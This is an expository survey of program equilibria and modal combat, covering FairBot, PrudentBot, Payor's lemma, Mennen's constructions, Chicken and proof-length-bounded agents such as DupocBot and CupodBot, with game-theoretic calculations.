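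*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes Payor's rule in words. A player betrays you if it defects even though there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent does not betray it. If a fair player has a proof that you cooperate, it also has a proof that you don't betray it, so it cooperates. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone. If you are fair and know that your opponent is fair, you know that it won't betray you, so you cooperate.

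This argument is easier to follow than the one for FairBot, but Payor's rule describes the same agent. In the discussion of Critch's post, Payor shows that his rule implies A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. If Alice cooperates, she does so because there is a proof of □A → B, so her cooperation is provable too. Together, these give a proof of B. Conversely, a proof of B is also a proof of □A → B, so Alice cooperates. This derivation does not need Löb's theorem, but showing that FairBot's original definition implies Payor's rule does. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* therefore notes that proving the two definitions of fairness equivalent still requires the theorem. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor also admits that the mechanism echoes Löb's theorem, and he uses it to give another proof of the theorem. He still suspects his constructions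 have a better foundation, but says he cannot yet explain why.

*Is there only one FairBot* (2026) adds another rule equivalent to FairBot, Slepnev's, under which an agent cooperates if it can prove that both players make the same move. The post also raises the question of whether FairBot is the only unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself. A commenter gave a counterexample, an agent that cooperates if it is provable that its opponent's cooperation is provable, written □□B. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent, because PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. On the chain, the agent cooperates with DefectBot at both w0 and w1, and PA+1 excludes only w0. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its second condition would cooperate with the agent.

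Payor's lemma does not remove the need for consistency assumptions. Under either definition, proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot still requires a theory such as PA+1. Alice's rule guarantees that when she cooperates, Bob's cooperation is provable. To conclude that Bob really cooperates, one must also believe that PA is sound.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes the same difficulty in an attempt to design a PrudentBot without a test agent. This agent cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates if the agent's cooperation is provable and defects if the agent's defection is provable. According to the paper, proving cooperation with FairBot would require a consistency assumption inside the imagined match as well as in the real one.

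A new calculation shows that adding this assumption does not produce a PrudentBot. With PA, the agent defects against both FairBot and CooperateBot from w1 on. With PA+1, it cooperates with both at every world. Its own defection is then provable only at w0, which PA+1 excludes, so the test of what happens if it defects never rules anything out. No adjustment of this kind can work because, by the theorem about rank-0 agents, an agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot needs information besides its opponent's moves against it.

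### What the remedies for matching pennies do here

The remedies for matching pennies affect cooperation very differently.

| Remedy | Matching pennies | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Authors choose among modal agents | No equilibrium | FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate in equilibrium |
| Private coins | Each player can guarantee 1/2 | Cooperation remains possible, alongside mutual defection |
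| Reflective oracle with causal reasoning | Each player gets 1/2 | Both players defect |
| Exploration | No equilibrium by itself | FairBots cooperate only if they tolerate exploratory defections |

FairBot's proof works when authors choose among deterministic modal agents, as in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*. It also works when agents have private coins, because an agent need not use its coin. FairBot can then cooperate if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability 1, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

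A new calculation shows that exploration interferes with cooperation by proof. Suppose that two identical FairBots each explore with probability 0.1 by tossing a fair coin for their move, so each defects at least 5% of the time. If they require a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability 1, they never find one. Both then defect except when they explore, and each gets 1.05 on average. If they accept a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.95, the proof is self-fulfilling again and each gets 1.95 on average. An opponent that doesn't explore can exploit this tolerance by deliberately defecting 5% of the time, but it gains only 0.05 on average.

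Causal reasoners defect when they use a reflective oracle, and even an agent designed to reciprocate cooperation may or may not cooperate, depending on which oracle it has. No counterpart of Löb's theorem ensures cooperation here, because the agent queries the oracle about what its opponent does rather than what can be proved about its opponent.

Private coins therefore have the smallest drawback of these remedies. One program can run PrudentBot's rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma and toss a coin in matching pennies, but its author has to write a separate rule for each game. Modal UDT was meant to make such rules unnecessary, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it reliably cooperates only with agents that search for proofs in much the same way.

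## Sharing the gains when the best outcome is unequal

Two FairBots make the same move. This suits the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the total payoff is 4 if both cooperate and only 3 if one defects alone. In other games, the total payoff is highest when one player gives way and their moves differ. Both players then want to avoid making the same move, but each would prefer the other to give way. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* studies this mix of shared and conflicting interests in a modified Prisoner's Dilemma with a much larger reward for defecting alone.

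| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium here and get 2 each, but they could do better by tossing coins. If each player independently cooperates with probability p, each expects

2p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 7p².

At p = 1/2 this is 3.25. It is highest at p = 4/7, where each player gets 23/7, or about 3.29. No independent mixing gives both players an equal payoff above this, because if player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their payoffs differ by 10(q − p) and are equal only when p = q.

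The players do better still if a fair coin decides which of them defects each time while the other cooperates. Each then gets 10 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 5. Two identical deterministic agents cannot do this, because they always make the same move. For example, two copies of modal UDT with the same search order again cooperate and get 2 each, because the payoffs rank in the same order as in the ordinary game.

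### Proofs as a shared signal

Mennen shows that the players can average 5 without a shared coin. Player 1 chooses between agents X1 and X2 with a fair coin, and player 2 chooses between Y1 and Y2 with another. The four rules are:

- X1 cooperates if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise defects.
- X2 defects if PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates.
- Y1 cooperates if PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.
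- Y2 cooperates if PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, my opponent defects", and otherwise defects.

On the chain of worlds, "PA is inconsistent" is true only at w0, so Y1 and Y2 respond only to their opponent's move at w0, while X1 and X2 ignore w0. The table gives a new calculation of the four matches, with player 1's move first. One agent exploits another if it defects while the other cooperates.

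| Match | w0 | w1 | w2 and later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and Y1 | (C,C) | (C,C) | (D,C) | X1 exploits Y1 |
| X1 and Y2 | (C,C) | (C,D) | (C,D) | Y2 exploits X1 |
| X2 and Y1 | (D,C) | (D,D) | (C,D) | Y1 exploits X2 |
| X2 and Y2 | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,C) | X2 exploits Y2 |

Player 1's move at w0 is the signal. It has no direct effect on the payoffs because w0 is only a step in the calculation. X1 signals C and X2 signals D. Y1 copies the signal, Y2 reverses it, and player 1's agent ends up playing the opposite of player 2's move. So player 1 gets the 10 if the numbers in the two agents' names match, and player 2 gets it if they differ.

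The players are in effect playing matching pennies to decide who exploits whom. As long as both keep using these agents, neither can gain by changing the odds of their own coin. Unlike in matching pennies, each player needs the other to read the result of the random choice, because otherwise they could not make opposite moves.

The arrangement is not an equilibrium, because either player can gain by submitting a different agent. If player 2 submits DefectBot, both X1 and X2 cooperate with it, and player 2 gets 10 every time. Player 1 can gain less, because Y1 cooperates only with an opponent that cooperates at w0, and Y2 only with one that defects at w0. A modal agent makes the same move at w0 against every opponent, so it can't exploit both Y1 and Y2. By a new calculation, player 1 can get at most 5.5 on average. DefectBot achieves this, getting 10 against Y2 and 1 against Y1.

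### Producing any pattern of moves

Mennen's Theorem 2 extends the signal to every game with finitely many players and actions, provided that at least one player has a choice of two actions. Players who choose their agents independently can then produce any joint distribution over their actions, including those in which the actions depend on each other.

In the proof, only player 1 randomizes. Player 1 prepares an agent for each combination of actions and draws one according to the desired distribution. The chosen agent's moves at the first N worlds are binary digits that encode what the other players should do, and after that it plays its own action from the combination. Each of the other players submits an agent that looks up the digits and plays the action they specify. N digits can encode 2ᴺ messages, so N must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations of the other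 players' actions.

In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, one digit is enough. Player 1 draws one of two agents at random, and player 2 submits Y1. The first agent cooperates at w0 and defects afterwards, and the second does the reverse. The first agent exploits Y1, and Y1 exploits the second. Each player gets 5 on average if player 1 is equally likely to draw either agent, but player 1 can get 10 by always submitting the first.

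Theorem 2 therefore describes what players can achieve by following a plan, not what they would agree to when each is free to switch. Mennen's next theorem shows that in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, players who are free to switch can also average 5.

### An equilibrium that pays 5 each

Theorem 3 states that the modified Prisoner's Dilemma has a Nash equilibrium in which each player expects 5. The construction replaces each of the four agents with an infinite sequence of agents, numbered from 0. The agent X1ₙ follows X1's rule, but also defects unless it can prove that X2ₖ exploits its opponent for every k below n. Likewise, X2ₙ must prove this about X1ₖ, Y1ₙ about Y2ₖ, and Y2ₙ about Y1ₖ.

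Player 1 submits X1ₙ with probability (1/20)(0.9)ⁿ, and X2ₙ with the same probability. Player 2 does the same with Y1ₙ and Y2ₙ. Each player's probabilities add to 1. The extra conditions don't change the results when both players use these agents. X1ₙ still exploits every Y1ₘ, every Y2ₘ still exploits X1ₙ, and so on, so each player still gets 10 half the time.

They do stop an agent that tries to exploit everyone. DefectBot now exploits only X1₀ and X2₀, because every later agent in player 1's sequences requires that an earlier one exploited its opponent. If player 2 submits DefectBot, it faces X1₀ or X2₀ a tenth of the time, so by a new calculation player 2 gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average, compared with 10 against the original pair.

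A more careful deviation also fails. Suppose player 1 submits an agent that exploits some of the Y2 agents, and let Y2ₙ be the highest-numbered one it exploits. This agent must defect at w0, so all the Y1 agents defect against it. For Y2ₙ to cooperate, the agent must also let Y1ₖ exploit it for every k below n.

| Player 2's agent | Probability | Player 1 gets at most |
|---|---|---|
| Y1ₖ with k below n | (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/2 | 0 |
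| Y1ₖ with k of n or more | 0.9ⁿ/2 | 1 |
| Y2ₖ with k of n or less | (1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹)/2 | 10 |
| Y2ₖ with k above n | 0.9ⁿ⁺¹/2 | 2 |

The total is at most 5 − 3.1(0.9)ⁿ, which is below 5 for every n. (Mennen's post mistakenly has 3.15 instead of 3.1, but this does not affect the argument.) If there is no highest number, the bound is 5. Either way, player 1 gains nothing by deviating, and similar arguments apply to the other deviations.

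The bound holds only if the weights do not fall too fast. Player 1 gains more by exploiting one more Y2 agent than it loses by giving way to one more Y1 agent, so the bound rises with n, but it stays below 5. If almost all the probability were on the agents numbered 0, DefectBot could exploit Y2₀ without giving way to any Y1 agent and would get nearly 5.5, as it does against the original pair.

The equilibrium requires each player to be willing to submit agents that the other will exploit half the time, whereas FairBot and PrudentBot are never exploited. Each player must also know the other's sequences and weights, and have no upper limit on the complexity of their own agents. About 12% of draws have n of 20 or more. Under the rules, an agent also examines how other agents behave against its opponent, which the definition of a modal agent does not directly allow, but Mennen cites a theorem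 by Barasz and colleagues to show that equivalent modal agents exist.

### Why the complexity cannot be bounded

According to Theorem 4, deterministic modal agents cannot avoid this complexity. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, a Nash equilibrium can give either player more than 2 only if the players use agents of unboundedly high rank. An agent's rank is the number of layers of test agents it consults.

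To see why, suppose that player 1 gets more than 2 in an equilibrium but uses only agents up to some maximum rank. Replace each agent with its simplest equivalent, and let X be one of player 1's agents with the highest rank. X can average more than 2 only by exploiting some agent Y that player 2 sometimes submits. Player 2 would like to replace Y with an agent Y′ that defects against X and otherwise gets the same results as Y. Y′ gets at least 1 against X, where Y got 0, so player 2 gains by switching and the supposed equilibrium fails.

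Player 1's other agents can't punish Y′ for defecting against X. To do so, an agent would have to consult X, which requires a higher rank than X, and no agent in use has one. Y′ can also tell X from the others. For each agent not equivalent to X, there is some opponent against which that agent and X play different moves, so Y′ can check how its own opponent plays against a finite list of these test opponents. Y′ defects if the results rule out every agent that it should treat as Y did. There may be infinitely many such agents, but Y′ only has to get the right result against a finite set with nearly all the probability.

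In Theorem 3, the players avoid this by having no highest-ranked agent. Whichever agent player 2 tries to cheat, player 1 might have submitted a higher-ranked one that checks for that cheating.

Limiting the programs can, however, guarantee that some equilibrium exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restricts players to a finite set of programs that always halt against each other. By Nash's theorem, there is then an equilibrium in which players may choose their programs at random, even in matching pennies. But a finite set does not guarantee 5 each in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma. If player 1 could submit only X1 or X2 and player 2 only Y1 or Y2, the even draw would be an equilibrium. The paper requires the set to contain every program that always takes the same action, however, so it includes DefectBot,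 and the even draw is no longer an equilibrium.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a later proposal for a theory of cooperation between learning agents, says that results from modal combat have "very limited scope", partly because the agents are made for specific games. Theorem 3 supports this criticism. Its agents reach the best average payoff only because Mennen knew the payoffs and designed both players' sequences together. Their rules would not help them find a similar arrangement in a game they were not written for.

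### What private coins add

Once agents can toss their own coins, simple ones can get more than 2. By Mennen's Theorem 6, every game between mixed-strategy modal agents has an equilibrium in which each player submits one agent without randomising over which to submit, and no other such choice of agents would make everyone better off. The submitted agents may themselves still randomise.

The modified Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple case, worked out here for the first time. Each agent cooperates with probability 4/7 if it can prove that the other does so, and otherwise defects. As with two FairBots, Löb's theorem guarantees that both cooperate with probability 4/7, and each gets 23/7 on average. If a player switches to an agent that cooperates with a different probability, the other agent always defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

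The general proof has the same structure. It starts from any equilibrium in definite agents and finds a set of mixed strategies that is better for everyone and cannot be improved further. Each new agent plays its part if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise acts like the old agent it replaces. If the old agents react to proofs, the failed attempt at a better deal could disturb their reasoning. Mennen adds a premise to every boxed statement in the old agents' formulas so that they disregard every world up to the first one at which some player breaks the deal. They then play as if the match had just begun. This step is unnecessary when the old agents ignore their opponents, as in the example above.

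Mennen calls the theorem "not very satisfying" because it compares the equilibrium only with other definite choices. Two players who submit definite agents with independent coins can each get at most 23/7, while a random choice among deterministic agents can give them 5.

Letting agents toss coins to choose their moves is not a simpler way to reach an average payoff of 5. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, this requires the two average payoffs to add to 10, so every match must end with exactly one defection. If an agent tosses a coin for its move, there is always some chance that both cooperate or both defect, because the other agent cannot see the result. Pareto optimal outcomes therefore require deterministic agents, and by Theorem 4 these agents cannot have bounded rank in equilibrium. So the mixed-strategy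 version has no Pareto optimal Nash equilibrium with agents of bounded rank (Theorem 7).

Mennen left two questions open:

1. Can a random choice among mixed-strategy agents of bounded rank give equilibrium payoffs that no definite choice of agents can give?
2. Does every game between mixed-strategy modal agents have a Pareto optimal Nash equilibrium?

In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the first question is whether bounded agents can do better than definite choices allow while still falling short of the best total of 10. Neither question has a well-known answer. Mennen had planned to use the second to test modal combat as a model of coordination. A yes would have been a good sign, while a no would have suggested that the model works well only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought a yes was plausible, but did not know how to interpret one that required agents of unbounded rank. Such a result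 would be weak evidence for the model, since an equilibrium that needs arbitrarily complex agents poorly describes what two real programmers could agree on.

### Agreeing on who should give way

A shared coin makes most of this machinery unnecessary. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives all the programs the same random sequence. Each program uses the sequence to place itself at a step of an imagined repeated game, simulates all the programs at earlier steps, and reacts to what they did. The process ends because every simulation starts at an earlier step. In equilibrium, the players can get any average payoffs that correlated play can produce, as long as each player gets more than their threat point. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma each threat point is 1, so the players can average 5 each. The shared coin can be public, whereas a coin used in matching pennies has to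 stay private.

But the same result covers 8 for one player and 2 for the other, so the players still have to choose a division. Most research on program games studies the equilibria themselves, but *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers what happens when the players fail to coordinate on one. If each player's program defects unless its own side gets 7, both players get 1.

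*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* discusses a MIRI workshop idea for agents that know each other's source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should accept any deal that gives the other player no more than the agent considers that player's fair share. Suppose player 1 thinks a fair split is 5 each, while player 2 thinks it is 4 for player 1 and 6 for player 2. Player 1 accepts deals that give player 2 up to 5, and player 2 accepts deals that give player 1 up to 4. The best deal both accept gives 4 to player 1 and 5 to player 2.

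They can produce these payoffs by both defecting one time in eight and having exactly one of them defect the rest of the time. The rule deliberately wastes some of the gains so that player 2 earns nothing by demanding more, since player 2 would also have got 5 by agreeing with player 1. Yudkowsky suggests adjusting the rule slightly so that a more extreme demand lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. The rule removes the incentive to exaggerate without leaving the players at 1 each whenever they honestly disagree.

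Modal agents also have to look for the same deal at the same time. Fallenstein suggested that they agree on an order for the possible deals and search for a proof of the Nth deal in PA+N, skipping any they find unacceptable. The agents then have to agree on the order instead of the outcome, and they may disagree about that too if several acceptable deals are left.

### Three pirates and their alliances

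When there are more than two players, groups can also conspire. In one of Mennen's examples, three pirates have ten gold coins to divide. Each proposes a division. If at least two propose the same one, they carry it out, and otherwise the coins go overboard.

Any division that all three pirates propose is a Nash equilibrium, because if one pirate changes a proposal, the other two still agree. None of these divisions is a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group could gain by switching together, because some pair can always do better by taking the third pirate's share. If the pirates plan to split the coins 4, 3 and 3, the second and third can propose 5 each for themselves and nothing for the first. The first can then offer the second 6 coins and keep 4, and the third can respond with an offer to the first.

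Neither proofs nor private coins change this, because any two pirates can submit agents that ignore everything else and propose the same division. Mennen considers the example a somewhat unfair test of modal combat. The difficulty is that each of the pirates' many Pareto optimal outcomes gives some pair a reason to leave it, not that the pirates miss an outcome that is better for everyone. He therefore asks only for Pareto optimal Nash equilibria in games with more than two players. With two players, the two requirements are the same.

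### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The best result for a driver is to go straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone. The worst is a crash, which happens when both go straight. The game has two pure equilibria, and in each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

*Modal Chicken* tries to build modal agents that swerve against copies of themselves, but otherwise swerve only when their opponent goes straight. Copies need an explicit exception because an agent that swerves against its copy faces an opponent that also swerves. The post's first serious attempt, CarefulBot, is meant to swerve if and only if its opponent goes straight. No modal agent can follow that rule directly, because it can act only on what is provable about its opponent's move. CarefulBot instead swerves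 if it can prove that its opponent goes straight, and otherwise goes straight.

The post's first theorem is that CarefulBot swerves against a copy of itself. The proof is by contradiction, but a commenter pointed out that it assumes whatever CarefulBot does is provable. The theorem is also false. If CarefulBot swerved against its copy, it would have a proof that the copy goes straight. But the copy does the same as CarefulBot, so it would also swerve, and PA would have proved something false. The two CarefulBots therefore crash.

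In a comment, Mennen objected that the name CarefulBot doesn't suit an agent that goes straight unless it has a proof. He suggested an agent that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent swerves. A new calculation compares the post's CarefulBot ("original") with Mennen's ("revised"). SwerveBot always swerves, and NerveBot always goes straight.

| | SwerveBot | NerveBot | Original CarefulBot | A copy of itself |
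|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | goes straight | swerves | goes straight, crash | goes straight, crash |
| **Revised** | goes straight | swerves | goes straight, other swerves | both swerve |

The post also proposes AstuteBot, which reasons in PA+2 about what its opponent can prove in PA+1. The author claims that AstuteBot goes straight against SwerveBot and CarefulBot, while CarefulBot swerves, and that it swerves against NerveBot and its own copy. A commenter found that the verbal description did not match the formal conditions, and the author also acknowledged that the whole construction might be nonsense. Mennen's simpler agent produces all of these results using only PA.

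Another commenter considered revised CarefulBots with different theories and argued that the one with the stronger theory wins. Working through the chain confirms this. Suppose one agent searches in PA+1 and the other in PA. Both go straight at w0. At w1 the PA agent swerves because its opponent went straight at w0, while the PA+1 agent disregards w0 and keeps going straight. From then on, the PA+1 agent can prove that its opponent swerves, so neither changes its move. With the original CarefulBot, it is instead the agent with the weaker theory that goes straight, while the other swerves.

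This resembles the contest in consistency assumptions in matching pennies, but this contest ends. NerveBot makes every revised CarefulBot swerve, however strong its theory, and gets the best possible payoff. The other player cannot do better than swerve, so the two agents are in equilibrium. But if both authors submit NerveBot, their agents crash.

Modal UDT can avoid crashing into a copy of itself. If two copies consider the same move first, a new calculation shows that both swerve from w2 on, because each can prove that swerving leads to the second-best outcome. If one considers swerving first and the other considers going straight first, their conclusions refute each other and both reach their defaults at w4. They crash if both default to going straight. If each defaults to the move it considers first, the one that considers swerving first swerves and the other goes straight.

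## Limited proof length and limited access to source code

The agents in the last few sections could find proofs of any length and read all of their opponent's code. A real program has to limit its proof search and may have access to only part of its opponent's code. FairBots still cooperate when proof length is limited, but in matching pennies the limit can determine who wins. Hiding the code restores even odds.

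### Löb's theorem with a length limit

□ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k characters. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers statements p(k) that mention the limit k. He shows that if PA proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k, then PA also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof depends on how cheaply one can apply a general result to a particular number:

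1. Choose a limit g(k) that is much smaller than k but grows faster than the number of digits in k. Let ψ(k) be the sentence "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. If ψ(k) has such a short proof, PA can check that proof and combine the two facts into a proof of p(k). For large k, the result still fits within k characters, so p(k) follows by assumption. This is what ψ(k) states, so PA has proved ψ(k) for all large k with a single proof of fixed length.
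3. To get a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, PA only has to add a few lines that contain the number k. Their length grows like the number of digits in k, so for large k the whole proof fits within g(k) characters.
4. The condition in ψ(k) is therefore true, and p(k) follows.

Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) follows from the code. By the theorem, they cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch writes that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all got this wrong at first. Most expected each copy to wait for the other until both searches ended without finding a proof.

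The two limits do not have to be equal. Critch proves that FairBots with limits m and n cooperate if both limits exceed a common threshold and each program extends its search enough to allow for the length of its opponent's code. A FairBot that can search much further than its opponent has no advantage over it.

### DupocBot and CupodBot

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two programs that search for proofs of limited length. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

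The limit on proof length can change the result of even a simple match. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

If the proof system is sound, DupocBot, like FairBot, is unexploitable, and CupodBot never defects against a cooperator. By the bounded theorem, when k is large, two DupocBots cooperate with each other and two CupodBots defect against each other, as they would with unlimited searches.

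The theorem does not help when DupocBot plays CupodBot, because no outcome of that match is self-fulfilling. If searches are unlimited, a new calculation on the chain of worlds shows that DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects at w0, and that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, (D,C), from w1 on. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome is also (D,C) when the limits are large, but left this as an open problem.

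Symmetry alone does not settle how DupocBot and CupodBot play against each other. CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D exchanged, so one might expect them to make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it would then defect while CupodBot cooperates, giving (D,C). But C and D are not exchanged in the program that checks the proofs. A statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection, so one bot's search could succeed where the other's fails.

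### Exchanging the two actions

Duclaux and colleagues complete this argument by choosing a proof system in which the actions are interchangeable. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

The sentences in these proofs also have to name programs, usually by a code number, but exchanging the action symbols would not change an ordinary number. The paper therefore builds each program's name from the action symbols and a number that the program shares with its mirror image. Exchanging the symbols then turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

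With these names, a search by one program succeeds exactly when the mirrored search by the other does, so a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves against each other. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, the outcome is (D,C) for every k. This settles the problem for the paper's own proof system, but Critch and colleagues had allowed any system that met some general conditions.

The paper also corrects an example from Critch and colleagues, who expected a program called DIMCID to cooperate with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If DIMCID provably defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false, so the whole statement is provable and DIMCID does defect. By the bounded theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent for large k. The same kind of spurious proof can make an agent take 5 dollars instead of 10.

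### What a failed search costs to prove

PA cannot prove that an unlimited proof search will fail, but it can prove that a limited one will. Only finitely many texts have at most k characters, so a proof can go through them one at a time and show that none is a proof of the statement. Such a proof is usually far longer than k characters.

Duclaux and colleagues show that a true statement about what a program plays sometimes has no proof of at most k characters. Their example is a program that plays C if it finds a proof of at most k characters that it plays D against itself, and otherwise plays D. Any such proof would make its own conclusion false, so the search finds none and the program plays D.

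This leaves some matches undecided. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its search fails, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot can cooperate only if it proves, in at most k characters, that its own search of that length against DefectBot fails. If such a proof exists, the outcome is (C,C); otherwise, DupocBot defects and DBot cooperates.

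Finding this proof would mean the system can prove, in about k characters, that no proof of about k characters ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof of consistency up to length n needs at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n characters are enough.

They checked their results in Lean, a programming language whose core verifies mathematical proofs. Twelve programs form 78 pairs, including each program paired with its own copy. For large k, Lean confirms a definite outcome for 69 pairs. The outcomes of the other nine depend on a question about proof length, and Lean confirms which outcome follows from each answer. In their account of the bounded theorem, Critch and colleagues had assumed that proving a proof of length k valid takes a number of characters proportional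 to k. The work replaces this assumption with a weaker bound verified in Lean, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem.

The unlimited version of PrudentBot uses PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. A version with a single proof-length limit k for both searches lacks PA+1, so it defects against DupocBot and against a copy of itself unless proofs that a search failed turn out to be short.

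A new argument suggests that PrudentBot could avoid this by using a much longer limit for its second search. Suppose it plays a copy of itself. If the copy's first search fails against DefectBot, a long proof can establish this by listing every text that search covers. If the copy's first search succeeds, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The second search therefore succeeds in both cases. PA can prove this for all k at once, so the bounded theorem applies to the first search and the copies cooperate for large k. However, the second limit may have to grow exponentially with the first.

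### A longer search in matching pennies

The same kind of long proof can reverse the result of a match in matching pennies. The calculations here are new. In the first of the two small matches, the matcher plays H if it can prove that the mismatcher plays H, and the mismatcher plays H if it can prove that the matcher plays T. Each plays T otherwise. With unlimited searches, the matcher wins because PA cannot prove that the matcher's search fails.

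Now give the matcher a limit of k characters and the mismatcher a limit of K.

1. The matcher's search fails. If it found a proof that the mismatcher plays H, the matcher would play H and the mismatcher would really play H. But the mismatcher plays H only after proving that the matcher plays T, which would be false.
2. The matcher therefore plays T. A proof of this can list every text of at most k characters. If the alphabet has a characters, there are roughly aᵏ such texts.
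3. If K is large enough for that proof, the mismatcher finds it, plays H and wins.

The mismatcher lost the unlimited match but wins this one because the matcher's search is now a finite calculation whose result PA can prove. The mismatcher won the second small match, but a matcher with a long enough search wins it for the same reason.

More generally, an agent can search for a proof of which move its opponent will make, then play the winning reply. It beats any opponent whose whole calculation fits into a proof within the agent's length limit. Against a proof-searching opponent with limit k, a limit somewhat above aᵏ is enough, though a much smaller one may also be enough. If the limits in the first match are equal, the matcher still plays T, but the winner depends on whether the proof that it does so fits into k characters.

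A longer proof search does not help against every opponent. Suppose the mismatcher runs the matcher's entire program and plays the opposite move. Any proof that traces this calculation step by step has to include the matcher's own search, so it will not fit within the matcher's limit. If no shorter proof exists, the matcher plays its default move, and the mismatcher wins because it has enough time to run the matcher's program to the end.

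Either programmer can continue this race by raising a number, as in the contest over consistency assumptions. An idealised agent needs no extra time to assume more consistency, but a real program needs more time for a longer search. The programs in Critch and colleagues' paper go through possible proofs in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots could finish in a fraction of a second if their programmers put the right proof first on the list. In matching pennies, the programmers have opposite interests, so neither would help the other find a short proof of their own agent's move.

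### Equilibrium in a finite set of programs

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for any finite set of programs that always halt, but not for Mennen's infinitely many modal agents. Mennen's proof needs an agent that beats nearly all of any given distribution of agents, and a finite set may not contain one.

The frozen counter-agents illustrate the difference. Suppose each author may choose any N up to 100 and either move at w0. An agent with N = 100 beats every agent with a smaller N. When both have N = 100, one player wins if their first moves agree and the other wins if they differ, which is ordinary matching pennies. In equilibrium, each author therefore chooses N = 100 and picks the first move with a fair coin. The same is true for any other maximum.

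An equilibrium in a finite set does not have to give each player 1/2. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues study contain no payoffs, so their results also apply to matching pennies if we read C as H and D as T. The table gives the winner for four of the programs when k is large.

| Matcher's program | Mismatcher: always H | Mismatcher: always T | Mismatcher: DupocBot | Mismatcher: CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
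| **Always H** | matcher | mismatcher | matcher | matcher |
| **Always T** | mismatcher | matcher | matcher | matcher |
| **DupocBot** | matcher | matcher | matcher | mismatcher |
| **CupodBot** | matcher | matcher | mismatcher | matcher |

If both players choose each program a quarter of the time, the matcher wins 3/4 of the matches, and neither player can change this by switching to a particular program. The mismatcher does badly because DupocBot and CupodBot both copy a predictable opponent's move, and no program in the set plays the opposite move.

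The paper's main set has eight programs, including DBot, which reverses its opponent's move when the opponent always plays H or always plays T. If proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit, each player can guarantee 1/2. The matcher does this by flipping a fair coin to choose between DupocBot and CupodBot, and the mismatcher by flipping one to choose between DupocBot and DBot. If the proofs do fit, DupocBot makes the same move as DBot and as EBot, another program in the set. The matcher can then guarantee 5/7. Both players choose DupocBot and CupodBot with probability 2/7 each, and DBot, EBot and the program that always plays H with probability 1/7 each. The value of the game with this set of programs therefore depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

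No pair of definite programs can be in equilibrium if the set of available programs contains the mirror image of each one. A matcher that knows the opponent's program can submit an identical one so that the moves agree, and a mismatcher can submit the mirror image so that they differ. Neither has to search further than the opponent does.

### Programs that see only part of the code

In an interview with Filan, Oesterheld notes that a developer can also deploy a program without revealing how it works, so the opponent's program has no code to respond to. Duclaux and colleagues study the cases between full access and none. In their model, each program receives a belief, a list of probabilities for the programs its opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but the program that receives it may not be able to tell which opponent it faces.

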